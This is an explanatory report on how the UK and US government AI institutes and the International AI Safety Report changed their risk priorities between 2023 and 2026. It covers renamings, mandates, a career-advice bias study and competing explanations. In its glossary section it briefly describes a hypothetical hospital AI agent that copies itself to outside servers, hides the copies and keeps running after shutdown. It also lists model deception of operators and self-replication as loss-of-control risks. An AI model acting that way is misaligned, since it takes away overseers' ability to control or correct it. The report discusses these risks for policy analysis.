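# How the UK and US AI institutes and the International AI Safety Report changed their risk priorities, 2023 to 2026

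## The institutes, the reports and the terms for AI risk

The United Kingdom and the United States each have a government institute that studies and tests advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Both governments announced their institutes around the time of the first AI Safety Summit, which the UK hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. The countries at the summit also backed what became the International AI Safety Report, a scientific report on the risks of AI chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both institutes originally had "safety" in their names, but the UK institute is now the AI Security Institute and the US institute has changed its name twice. The report's list of risks has also changed from edition to edition.

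People disagree about how significant these changes are. A government can rename an office while its staff keep running the same tests, or quietly stop a line of work without changing the name. The risk framing is what matters: which harms an official body names, how it groups and orders them, and which it treats as its own responsibility. Showing that a framing has changed requires knowing what it was at the start.

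### What the governments set up in 2023

The UK institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a research team that the government announced in April 2023. "Frontier AI" meant the most advanced systems of the day. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the summit. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, then wrote to the chair of a House of Lords committee. Her letter, *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), described the Taskforce's move into "a more permanent structure".

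The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the founding paper that ministers put before Parliament, describes how the Taskforce was split. The Taskforce's researchers became the core of the institute, while its other jobs, such as finding uses for AI in public services, stayed with the technology department. The government had put an initial £100 million into the Taskforce. It promised to match the Taskforce's 2024–25 funding every year for the rest of the decade, as long as the institute could show that it still needed that much.

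The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) announced that the US institute would be part of an existing agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops technical standards and methods of measurement. The institute would support duties that President Joe Biden had given the department in an executive order earlier that week. Akin Gump's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), a law firm's note, dates the announcement to 1 November. A day later, NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium on ways to evaluate AI systems. The US institute had less money than the UK one. Congress set aside $10 million for it in the 2024 budget, according to the Insights Association's *NIST Launches AI Safety Institute*.

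The scientific report had the widest backing. The UK government's *'State of the Science' Report to Understand Capabilities and Risks* (2023) lists 29 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union at the summit. The UK commissioned Bengio to chair the work. Academics would write the text, a panel of representatives from the participating countries would advise them, and the UK would supply the secretariat. According to a later release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, that secretariat is inside the UK institute, so the report and the institute have never been wholly separate. However, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) states that the independent experts had full discretion over its content.

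None of the three bodies licenses AI models. The UK government wrote that its institute "is not a regulator", would take no responsibility for release decisions, and would not certify any system as safe. Its tests depend on companies granting it access. Leading developers had pledged to give the Taskforce priority access, and the government hoped they would offer the institute the same. The American arrangement is similar. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the US institute's web page under its newest name, lists "voluntary agreements" with developers among the institute's tasks.

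The chair's statement in the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records an agreement between countries and companies to test the next generation of models for national security, safety and societal risks. The UK government added in a press release that the models would be tested both before and after deployment, and that governments would have a role in the testing. Testing a model before its developer releases it, often by a government body, is called pre-deployment testing.

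The International AI Safety Report has even less power. It summarises existing research, adds no new material and, under the terms of its commission, recommends no policy or regulation.

This makes their priorities harder to identify than those of a licensing agency, which leaves a record of approvals and refusals that anyone can count. The evidence is mostly what these bodies chose to test, what they published about it, and how they described their own job.

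### The harms in scope at the start

In its founding paper the UK government listed four areas for the institute's first evaluations:

- *Dual-use capabilities* covered what a model could do for someone who wants to cause harm: cybercrime, biological or chemical science, persuasion, large disinformation campaigns, getting hold of weapons.
- *Societal impacts* covered psychological effects, privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, systemic discrimination, and effects on democracy and trust in institutions.
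- *System safety and security* was about safeguards, and how easily a determined person gets round them.
- *Loss of control* covered a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself, or adapt when people try to intervene.

Social harms were a separate area, second on the list. The government intended staff to do some of this work after a model's release, using usage data and incident reports, and to build on existing work by British research centres. The suggested research projects included ways to check training data for bias and to reduce the filter bubbles that personalised assistants create.

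In her foreword to the paper, Donelan warned that AI could change labour markets faster than any earlier technology, but none of the four evaluation areas includes employment. The government named this harm without making it part of the institute's work, and counting only the harms a document mentions would miss that difference.

The paper also justifies having a state institute by arguing that only governments can run evaluations that touch on national security, because the work needs very sensitive knowledge. This is a good argument for testing whether a model helps with chemical weapons, but a much weaker one for testing whether it gives biased advice, which universities can do and were doing. So even in 2023, with social harms plainly in scope, the case for the institute was strongest where security was at stake. The summit's first roundtable had a similar emphasis. Its subject was misuse,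 including risks to biosecurity and cybersecurity, according to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023 roundtable chairs summaries* (2023).

All of this was still a plan, and testing had barely begun. In *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, a February 2024 summary for the trade body techUK, Buckley (2024) described the institute's first milestone as building a process to assess the next generation of systems.

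The American founding documents describe tasks more than harms. The U.S. Department of Commerce wanted standards for the safety, security and testing of models, standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and places where researchers could evaluate "emerging AI risks" and address "known impacts". None of these tasks mentions a particular weapon or disaster. Akin Gump also included mitigating algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy in the new institute's work. Social harms were therefore in scope for the US institute too, but as subjects for standards and good practice, whereas the British paper had set out plans to test particular models.

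The commission for the scientific report covered the risks of frontier AI in general and left the writers to choose which ones to list. DevelopmentAid's *Safety of advanced AI under the spotlight* describes the interim version as dealing with advanced general-purpose AI, meaning AI that can do many kinds of task.

### The terms, with one example

Suppose a hospital group buys a general-purpose AI agent, which can write and run code by itself, and lets it work on the hospital network. Most of the terms in the official documents describe some way this could go wrong.

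A criminal might use the same model to break into the hospital's systems, lock the patient records and demand a ransom. This is an example of malicious use, or misuse, in which people deliberately use AI to do damage. A threat model describes who could cause the harm, the steps they would take, and what the AI adds to those steps. The sequence of steps is called the pathway. Here the criminal has to find a flaw in the hospital's software, write code that exploits it, get in, lock the records and collect the money. The model might help a lot with the first two steps and hardly at all with the last. Uplift is how much more the criminal can do with the model than with other available tools, so a model that only repeats what a search engine would find gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming.

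Testers rarely test a whole pathway, because that could mean attacking a real hospital. Instead they test one step, such as whether the model can find flaws in a practice system, and infer the rest. That inference can be wrong, because a hospital with good backups may suffer little harm even if every earlier step of the attack succeeded.

The agent can also cause harm when no criminal is involved. If the staff ask it to remove duplicate patient records and it deletes real ones, that is a malfunction, meaning that the system fails or acts against the intent of the people who operate it.

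The agent might also work as intended and still do harm because it is so widely used. If every hospital in the country buys it, thousands of programmers may lose their jobs, and one fault at the supplier could stop work at all the hospitals at once. The International AI Safety Report uses the term "systemic risk" for harm from the wide use of AI across society.

Loss of control means that AI systems act outside anyone's control and that control is hard or impossible to regain. In the example, the agent copies itself to outside servers, hides the copies from the hospital's staff and keeps running after they switch off the original. If the agent ignored an instruction and a technician simply shut it down, that would be a malfunction but not loss of control, because control was easy to regain. The International AI Safety Report puts loss of control under malfunctions, whereas the UK government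 gave it a separate heading in 2023.

The categories overlap, so a topic can move to a different heading without anyone having dropped it. Persuasion appears twice in the British paper, as a tool for malicious actors and as a societal impact. The paper classes bias as a societal impact, but an agent that gives worse advice about some groups of patients is also fairly clearly malfunctioning.

"Security" needs the most care because its meaning changed. In 2023 the UK government defined AI security as protecting AI systems from attack, such as attempts to steal or disrupt a model. It defined AI safety far more broadly, as preventing harms from AI, whether deliberate or accidental, and physical, psychological, social or economic. Under those definitions, a chemical weapon made with a chatbot's help is a safety problem. A security framing later commonly meant a focus on threats to the state and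 on crime, chiefly cyber, chemical, biological and criminal misuse, so much of what officials now call security would have counted as safety in 2023.

### Deciding before the evidence is in

Officials have to rank these harms before they know how likely most of them are. The International AI Safety Report calls this the evidence dilemma. Suppose a new model is good at finding flaws in hospital software, but no criminal has yet used it that way. A government that acts now may spend money and slow down a useful product to prevent an attack that would never have happened. If it waits for proof, the proof may be an attack that locks hospitals out of their patients' records for a week.

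More research eases the dilemma, but AI systems change so quickly that some of the evidence is always about older models. Acting too early and acting too late also harm different people to different degrees. A minister who mainly wants investment will worry about acting too early, while one who has just lived through a cyberattack will worry about acting too late. They could agree on every research finding and still rank the harms differently. A change in official priorities is therefore, on its own, weak evidence that the science has changed.

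### How a change of framing shows

The observable evidence of a body's priorities is its name, its mandate, its teams and funding, the tests it publishes, and the order and length of topics in its texts, though some of these are better evidence than others.

Names are the easiest thing to change. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced an order of 29 September 2026 to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", and Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, reported that it directs federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in official communications. The US institute's newest name contains the new term, but because the change of wording is government-wide, it is almost no evidence of which risks the institute studies.

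Mandates are better evidence of priorities, provided they are specific. *About us* said the AI Safety Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. The AI Security Institute now aims to give governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". Neither statement names a specific harm, and almost any programme of tests would fit either. Lists of tasks are more informative, and a change of parent department can be too. The UK institute began in the technology department and now belongs to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates policy across government.

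Staff and money are harder to reallocate just for appearances. But the founding sums, £100 million in the UK and $10 million in the US, are totals. They roughly indicate how much each government cared about AI risk, but not how it divided that concern between bioweapons and bias.

An institute's published tests are probably the best sign of what it does, and they can contradict its name. In November 2024, while the US institute still had "safety" in its title, it set up a taskforce with defence, energy and homeland security officials to test models for national security risks. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* lists nuclear, chemical, biological and cyber security among its subjects. NIST keeps a public list of the institute's work under all three names, from joint tests with the UK institute to assessments of Chinese models, but the list leaves out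 any work officials chose not to publish.

The order and length of topics matter most for the scientific report, which has no tests of its own. A topic may shrink because it became less important, because there was no new evidence, or because the writers moved it to another chapter, so the wording needs checking along with the page count. Bengio's group also published two short key updates between full editions. PR Newswire's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released* (2025) explains that the field was moving too fast for a single annual report. The Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) describes that update as covering technical safeguards and risk management. A harm's absence from a text with that scope doesn't necessarily mean it became a lower priority.

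Any one of the five can mislead, so it helps to check the dates. A change in testing that came before a renaming cannot have resulted from it. The online reference site Longterm Wiki dates the British institute's renaming to February 2025. *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025), from the American advocacy group ARI, dates the first American renaming to 3 June 2025. The second full edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 3 February 2026, the date of PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026).

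| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October 2023 | Sunak announces the UK institute, as the AI Safety Institute |
| 1 November 2023 | The Biden administration announces the US institute, as the US AI Safety Institute |
| 2 November 2023 | The UK announces Bengio's commission for a "State of the Science" report |
| May 2024 | Bengio's group publishes the interim report |
| January 2025 | First full edition of the International AI Safety Report |
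| February 2025 | The UK institute becomes the AI Security Institute |
| 3 June 2025 | The US institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) |
| 15 October 2025 | First key update to the International AI Safety Report |
| 25 November 2025 | Second key update |
| 3 February 2026 | Second full edition of the International AI Safety Report |
| Autumn 2026 | The US institute becomes the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) |

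## Four explanations of why official priorities changed

Peter Kyle, then the British technology secretary, renamed the UK institute on 14 February 2025 and over the next ten days gave three reasons for it: the institute should concentrate on severe security risks, it had always done so, and AI systems had become better at dangerous things. The second reason is hard to reconcile with the first, which implies a change of focus. Critics offered a fourth explanation, that the government wanted to please Washington and the AI industry. Much the same argument began in the United States in June, when Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, renamed the American institute.

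Most of the debate repeats or combines four explanations. *Political retreat* means governments dropped harms that were inconvenient to growth, industry or allies. *Specialisation* means they deliberately assigned a small state body to severe, testable security threats and left other harms to others. *Continuity* means the work stayed the same under a new name. *Revision on evidence* means priorities changed in response to new capabilities and incidents. Many people who argued for one of these explanations were writing about a single institute within a day or two of its renaming, so they were often predicting what would happen.

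### Political retreat

The British version starts with Rishi Sunak's promise, when he set up the institute, that it would explore "all the risks", from "social harms like bias and misinformation" to the most extreme (The Independent, *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*). In February 2025 Kyle's department announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies AI and society, objected that the government had "previously committed to tackling" these risks through the institute, and said it was unclear whether it still had a plan for them. Politico found matching edits on the institute's website: "societal impacts" had become "societal resilience", and a reference to "unequal outcomes" had gone (quoted in Transformer, *The AI Security era has begun*).

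The other half of the argument is that Britain had a motive to please the Trump administration. In the week of the renaming, the US vice president, JD Vance, told a summit in Paris that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the future of AI, as Axios (2025) reported. Britain then joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit's declaration. The UK government's press release on the renaming, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, also announced a partnership with the American AI company Anthropic. Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy, described the new name as primarily "the UK attempting to suck up to Trump".

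The timing suggests that Vance's speech influenced Kyle, but it is weak evidence. The government had its own reason for not signing the Paris declaration, which was that the text lacked "practical clarity" on global governance. The department is also unlikely to have arranged a new criminal misuse team with the Home Office in the few days after the speech. If American politics did influence Kyle, Trump's election the previous November probably mattered more than anything Vance said.

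Critics of the renaming often belong to organisations that worry about present-day harms, the best known being the AI Now Institute, an American research group. The statement by Khlaaf (2025), AI Now's chief AI scientist, was about the UK institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory, which she took as a sign that the government was turning to military uses of AI. She did not complain that the government had cut bias. She welcomed the prospect of the institute investigating the dangers of military uses, but feared that "under the banner of security" it would examine military systems superficially and give them "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators insulated from partnerships with industry.

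*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) gives the longer argument behind that statement. Engineers who build dangerous systems work to a risk threshold, a level of exposure above which someone must act. For nuclear power, the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, and a design target a thousand times lower. He also thought that in a democracy technologists should only estimate the risk, and that the public and its elected representatives should decide how much to accept. AI has no agreed threshold. According to Khlaaf and West, companies and "AI safety" organisations have set their own, and they justify loose ones by citing an arms race with China and speculative threats to human existence.

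If they are right, a security framing is itself a concession to industry, because it speeds the sale of poorly tested systems to armed forces. This is a serious argument about who gains from the framing, but a much weaker explanation of why a particular minister acted in a particular week. Most of the argument also concerns American defence policy.

A month before the 2026 summit in New Delhi, the AI Now Institute and two partner organisations wrote in an essay that the safety vision of the first summit had "diluted over time". But they also complained that the formal agreements, from Bletchley onwards, covered "a narrow band of future-looking risks" and contained much less about labour, competition and children's safety online. If they are right, governments had less to retreat from than Birtwistle suggests. The UK institute's founding paper is some evidence against their view, since social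 harms were second on its list of areas to test.

*Renaming the US AI Safety Institute Is About Priorities, Not Semantics* (Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, 2025) is the fullest statement from the United States. Paulo Carvão is a former IBM executive at the Harvard Kennedy School. The paper contrasts two visions of AI governance, one built on reducing long-term risk and on public accountability, the other on speed and competition. The old institute declared that "beneficial AI depends on AI safety". In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to reimagine the institute as a single "front door" to the government for AI companies. When Lutnick later announced the institute's replacement, he said that standards would no longer limit innovators.

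They also analysed 10,068 public comments on the administration's AI Action Plan. Nearly 94% of civil society respondents emphasised the public interest, responsible AI and safety, while 41% of Big Tech submissions supported accelerating development. They conclude from this that the administration ignored civil society and that the renaming "codifies governing intent".

The comments are weaker evidence than the OpenAI letter. People were responding to a plan for the whole of AI policy, not to a proposal about the institute, and 41% is a minority even of Big Tech. Three months later, the Commerce Department called the renamed institute "industry's primary point of contact" in the government, which is very close to what OpenAI had asked for. The order of events is consistent with the letter having influenced the department, but doesn't prove that it did.

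A month earlier, the day after Lutnick's announcement, Carvão had been milder. He thought the new institute kept some of the old one's core objectives, and he found the emphasis on standards reassuring. But he thought the sociotechnical side of safety, meaning how AI systems affect people and institutions once they are in use, had gone "out of fashion". Neither article names a test or project that the institute had stopped.

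### Specialisation

The defenders of a narrow institute made their case before either institute was renamed, which counts in their favour. *Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) examines which checks on advanced AI a state should carry out itself. It studies nine inspection systems in other industries, from aircraft certification to medical software approval. Public bodies did more of the work when the information was sensitive, checking a company's claims was expensive, the risks were uncertain, or outsiders could be seriously harmed. In aviation, a public body designs the inspection, collects the evidence and judges it. For radio devices, private auditors collect and judge the security evidence, and the public body assesses the auditors.

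If AI followed this pattern, the state would run the safety-critical tests, especially those in which examiners see some of a model's inner workings. Private auditors under public oversight could review company governance and run the tests that use only a model's answers. Stein and colleagues advised the institutes to "prioritize critical audits". They acknowledged that they recorded who inspects each industry but did not measure whether the inspections work.

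The next premise is that governments have secret knowledge, a point the UK government had already made in 2023. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024), a proposal for an early warning system, argues that the US government should be able to evaluate models itself, partly because companies can't see the classified information its agencies hold on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. If a model explains how to make a toxin more stable, for example, an evaluator has to know whether the explanation is correct and whether it supplies a step that real weapons programmes found hard. Few people outside government know this, and officials who do can't publish it.

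The argument also requires that somebody else can deal with the other harms. This premise is the weakest. Kyle (2025) told the chair of the House of Commons science committee in a letter that his department was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports work on technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through a programme on checking AI products. But a scheme that supports outside projects is not a laboratory and has no access to models that companies haven't released. Universities can test for bias, but only once a model is public. If the institute is the only outside body with access to a model before release, and it doesn't look for bias, then quite possibly nobody independent does until after release.

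Kyle also made an argument about legitimacy. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he said that the institute's staff "are not politicians – nor should they be", and so they do not decide what counts as bias. This is Starr's principle again. Kyle used it to keep scientists out of a contested social question, while Khlaaf and West use it against the security framing, to keep technologists from deciding how much danger is acceptable. Both uses seem fair, but the principle is not a reason to prioritise security over bias. How many deaths to risk is also a political question, and a scientist can measure whether a model treats two groups of patients differently without ruling on what fairness requires.

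In the US, the argument was about whether the institute would survive. Before the institute was renamed, the policy newsletter Hyperdimensional's *On the US AI Safety Institute* argued that the federal government needs a "robust capacity" to evaluate whether determined malicious actors could use AI to cause catastrophic harm. It said the institute already did this, so the government should keep it and give it more money. Later, the Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* estimated that a much larger version of the renamed institute would cost $155 million to $275 million to set up and $67 million to $155 million a year to run. Even the lower running cost is more than six times the original institute's $10 million. Specialisation in this sense is expensive. A government that only drops some of its work saves money, and it can call that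 specialising whether or not it does the remaining work any better.

Transformer also gave a tactical explanation. It argued that tying AI ethics to catastrophe prevention had made it harder to act on catastrophes, because Republicans would reject a whole package over one part of it, and that calling the work "security" would protect it. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) gave a similar reason, that for some people "AI safety" had stretched to cover emotional harm, a highly partisan subject. It also attributed the change to the growing habit of treating technology as a form of national power.

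The Center, an American advocacy group, criticized the result, arguing that the UK institute would now cover only harms with "a clear perpetrator", such as fraud and cyberattacks. It compared this to ignoring an aircraft's safety and "only worrying about who the pilot is". The objection is strong against an agenda limited to misuse, which would miss harms without a perpetrator, such as an AI system failing while running an electricity grid. It is less accurate about Kyle's plan, because he also said in Munich that the staff wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control.

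### Continuity under a new label

Kyle said in the British press release that the institute's work "won't change". Ten days later, in a written statement to Parliament titled "AI Security Institute", he said the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit" and the priorities they had "always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the institute's chair, said its focus had been on security "from the start".

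This explanation holds that an institute is defined by the work its staff do, and that the staff were mostly testing for serious threats before the renaming and would continue to do so afterwards. The old name described a wider job than this, so the new name was more accurate. The US institute's record gives this explanation some support, because the institute had set up its national security taskforce, as NIST announced at the time, more than six months before Lutnick changed the name.

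The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) took the same view of the American renaming. Its president, Brad Carson, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name" and welcomed the emphasis on security vulnerabilities, model evaluations and risks from both domestic and foreign models. ARI added that the US president's budget proposed to maintain funding for AI research, though that category covers much more than the institute's own budget. Carson had expressed a hope about the British renaming a few months earlier. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* quotes him as saying that the title might change but the work "needs to go on".

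Carson may have been expressing a hope in June as well. ARI lobbies for oversight of AI, and an organisation that wants a new government to keep an office has good reason to praise the government for keeping it. Others made similar appeals. Brookings, a Washington think tank, had urged the Trump administration to preserve whatever helped American AI innovation and trustworthiness, and to make the AI institute a permanent part of its plans. It is sensible for supporters to say these things, but they are not observations of what the staff did next.

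A leaked early draft of the announcement is better evidence. *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (Axios, 29 May 2025) reported that the draft gave the agency largely the same responsibilities as before, including international work. Five days later Lutnick announced a different name, without "safety" in it. So at least at the drafting stage, officials had mostly kept the agency's tasks but had not settled its name. But only one of Axios's sources had seen the draft, and the final version could have changed the tasks as well as the name.

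The British government's statements are inconsistent about whether the institute's priorities changed. One press release said that the work wouldn't change, but also that the institute would gain a criminal misuse team and would not focus on bias. The release's wording, "will not focus", describes a decision, whereas Kyle's statement to Parliament that the team's work "doesn't centre on" bias describes existing practice. If the institute was already doing little work on bias, Kyle is right about continuity, and the critics were objecting to the loss of a programme that barely existed. Otherwise, its priorities did change. Only the institute's projects from before February 2025 can show which is true.

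### Revision on evidence

One explanation is that officials rank harms by their estimated likelihood and severity, and that the ranking changed because new findings changed those estimates.

Kyle used this explanation in Munich. He reported "a clear upward trend" over the previous 18 months in the AI capabilities most relevant to national security. He described incidents, including one in which criminals stole $25 million by using live deepfakes to impersonate bank officials on a video call. He cited DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had just surprised the industry, as proof of how suddenly the field could change. He credited the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report with the warning that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from the people who misuse them.

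New evidence is the natural first guess for why the International AI Safety Report changed its priorities. Much of the report's purpose is to revise its findings as evidence changes, and Yoshua Bengio's group publishes key updates to keep up with the research. The group has no testing programme to defend, and no minister can instruct it on content, although the countries that nominate its advisory panel have interests of their own. Evidence is a less natural first guess for a body that a minister can rename.

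The evidence explanation has two gaps when applied to the British renaming. The eighteen-month trend goes back from February 2025 to August 2023, before the institute existed, so it can't by itself explain why ministers acted when they did. More importantly, evidence that models are getting better at cyberattacks is a reason to do more work on cyberattacks, but not to do less on bias, and Kyle cited no finding that bias had become rarer or less harmful. Someone who favours the evidence explanation can fairly answer that a fixed number of researchers has to go where the danger is growing fastest, but that answer relies on a choice about how to use scarce staff, which is part of the specialisation explanation.

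The evidence an institute finds also depends on where it looks. An institute that hires hacking specialists will produce findings about hacking, which will then justify hiring more such specialists. Its priorities and its evidence can both shift towards hacking for years, even if the risk itself has changed little. A change in priorities should count as a response to evidence only if the finding came before the change, and ideally from outside the institute.

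### What to expect if each explanation is right

Each explanation leads to different expectations about the five observable signs and about dates.

| Sign | Political retreat | Specialisation | Continuity | Revision on evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | Loses words that allies or industry dislike | Describes a narrower job | Changes, but nothing else does | Has no particular reason to change |
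| Mandate | Drops awkward harms, and nobody takes them over | Drops some harms and says who will handle them | Lists the same tasks in new words | Adds or drops harms, with a finding behind each change |
| Teams and funding | Work on social harms loses staff and money, and security work need not gain any | Money and security experts move to a few difficult tests | Teams keep roughly their old shares | Teams grow where results have become more worrying |
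| Published tests | Tests of social harms stop, and results that embarrass favoured companies become rare | Tests become deeper in fewer fields, and more of them stay secret | The same kinds of test appear before and after | New tests follow new capabilities |
| Order and length of topics | Some harms shrink although the evidence for them has grown | Harms outside the remit leave the institute's texts but stay in the scientific report | Topics keep their places | Topics grow and shrink with the research |
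| Timing | Changes follow elections, summits or lobbying | Changes follow a plan or a review of the institute's role | Work stays steady across the renaming, or changed well before it | Findings or incidents come before the change |

Some evidence hardly helps to choose between the explanations. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had taken over the UK institute. One would expect this appointment from an institute that was specialising in security. Khlaaf would also expect it from one that was drifting towards the defence establishment, and a defender of continuity could say that the institute had always needed such people.

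Published tests are also hard to interpret. Kyle said in Munich that Britain would share some test results with allies but could not discuss them publicly. Fewer published results might therefore mean that less testing was done or that more of it was kept secret.

Signs that easily fit only one or two of the explanations are more useful. If officials cut their work on a harm while the evidence for it grew, neither continuity nor revision on evidence can explain the cut. Checking whether another body actually took over the abandoned work is a better way to tell specialisation from retreat than relying on ministers' statements at the time.

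### Explanations that can be true together

Several of these explanations are compatible. Transformer said both that Kyle was courting Trump and that a narrower institute was a good idea. A minister can also rename an institute to please an ally while its staff continue the same work. Rising AI capabilities can lead a government to specialise. The explanations conflict only over whether the staff's work changed, which the continuity explanation denies.

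The causes may also differ between countries. *Position* (2026), a paper on verifying the safety of AI, lists the two renamings alongside the changing titles of the international summits, from "Safety" in 2023 to "Action" in 2025 and "Impact" in 2026. It argues that each shift had "an independent cause" but that all moved public attention away from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. In Transformer's view, however, the British renaming refocused the institute on catastrophic risks. Both could be right, since *Position* is about the dominant public language and Transformer was writing about the institute's work, but neither the language nor the work can safely be inferred from the other.

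Why the priorities changed is a separate question from whether the changes were wise. Transformer suspected an undignified motive but called the outcome sensible, while the Center for AI Policy gave a fairly sympathetic account of the causes but called the outcome potentially dangerous. Birtwistle warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, citing scandals in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain. The strength of that warning doesn't depend on Kyle's reasons. Even a change that faithfully followed the evidence could be bad if the evidence mainly concerned the harms that are easiest to test.

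### Where the explanations part

The main factual disagreement is whether the institutes' work changed at all. Settling it would require comparing projects, teams and tests from before and after each renaming, because the people who announced the new names and their critics were both describing intentions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of weaknesses in AI governance, identifies two shifts in the British mandate within 15 months, first a narrowing from broad safety to national security and then the renaming that made it formal. If that is right, part of the change came before the new name. It could then be true both that the work would continue, as Kyle said in February 2025, and that the institute had given up part of its original job, as critics said.

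The order of events also matters, because officials may defend a decision with evidence that arrived only after they made it. Trump's election cannot explain a priority that was already in place before it. Lutnick renamed the US institute almost four months after Kyle renamed the UK one, so the two decisions need to be checked separately.

The UK and US cases also differ in who made the decisions. No law created the UK institute, so ministers could redirect it without asking Parliament. In Munich, Kyle said, "I am renaming our AI Safety Institute", and added that he had instructed it to test models from any country. In the United States, the commerce secretary announced the 2025 change, but the 2026 name came from higher in the administration. *Does the Trump Administration’s Campaign to Rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’ Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes how, while every flight in the country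 was grounded, the homeland security secretary corrected a reporter for saying "AI". According to *AP sources* (PBS News, 2026), US institute officials have also been reporting informally to a White House office.

A minister's approval of a change doesn't rule out a scientific reason for it, because scientists may have asked for the change. But if the staff learned of their new priorities from a press release, it is much less likely that the priorities changed because of evidence.

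## Did the UK institute's work change when its name did?

Most of the UK institute's work continued through the renaming in February 2025. The main exception is research on bias, but the institute had mostly moved away from that during 2024, before Donald Trump's re-election. So Kyle was close to right that the work "won't change", though his critics were also right that the institute had given up part of its original job.

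### What Kyle announced

Kyle's department described the change in a press release on 14 February, and again on 24 February in a letter to a Commons committee chair and a written statement to Parliament. All three documents contain the same list of threats. The institute would study how people could use AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks, and commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

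The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team that would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry. The UK government said the team would look for ways to stop abusers from making sexual images of children with AI, in support of a planned law against owning AI tools optimised for that purpose. In the press release, the government also said that the institute "will" partner with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence laboratory whose involvement worried Khlaaf. Ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the institute's experts already "collaborate closely" with Dstl on what advanced AI can do in dual-use science, which could help make medicines or weapons, so it is unclear how much of the partnership was new.

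In the letter, Kyle also said the change matched "public expectations of an organisation like the Institute", a reason that was not in the press release. He cited no survey or consultation. The written statement, titled "AI Security Institute", praised American companies for taking security risks seriously, but said the institute should scrutinise models from every country, including both closed models and open ones, which anyone can download and run. This was less of a change than it sounded, because the UK government had put open-source systems in scope in 2023.

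The press release does not mention AI systems escaping human control, but Kyle raised the subject in his Munich speech and again in both documents of 24 February. Meyer (2025), in the Fortune report *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, inferred that the institute "no longer appears to be focusing on potential for AI running amok". That was a reasonable guess from the press release, but it turned out to be wrong.

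### The institute's earlier turn towards security

A year before the renaming, the AI Safety Institute (2024) published the first detailed account of its tests, and one of the three case studies was about bias. This is hard to reconcile with Hogarth's claim that security had been the focus from the start.

The researchers wrote profiles of teenagers with different interests, hobbies and personalities, and varied the teenager's sex and the parents' occupations. A language model playing the teenager's friend then recommended a career. For a teenager who liked French and history and had affluent parents, one model suggested becoming a diplomat in 93% of its answers and a historian in 4%. When the parents were less affluent, it suggested diplomat in 13% and historian in 74%. The researchers chose careers because biased advice could plausibly change what a real person earns. They also repeated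 an earlier study of image generators, and found that newer models made better pictures but still reproduced stereotypes.

The institute did some work on bias that it could have repeated on unreleased models, but this seems to be nearly all it published on the subject. In the same document, it said its next studies of social harm would concentrate on "psychological and epistemic impacts", meaning effects on people's minds and beliefs. Its first results from testing several models, released in May 2024, covered cyber, chemistry and biology, safeguards, and autonomous systems, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report*.

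*Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which the institute published on 24 October 2024, no longer listed bias among its priorities. Societal impacts were still one of four priorities, but the examples were now whether AI can manipulate people's beliefs and whether its advice is safe. The societal impacts team had also begun to study "criminal misuse and social destabilisation", four months before Kyle announced a criminal misuse team. The institute said it chose risks with the greatest potential for harm, especially where government had special expertise, as in national security, and where it would not duplicate work elsewhere. Three weeks later, in *Our First Year*, its director, Ilott, and chief technology officer, Leung, wrote that it focused on "the gravest of risks".

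The October list came out twelve days before the US presidential election, so Trump's victory cannot explain it. But scientists may not have made the decision alone, since the institute reported to ministers throughout and a Labour government had replaced Sunak's in July.

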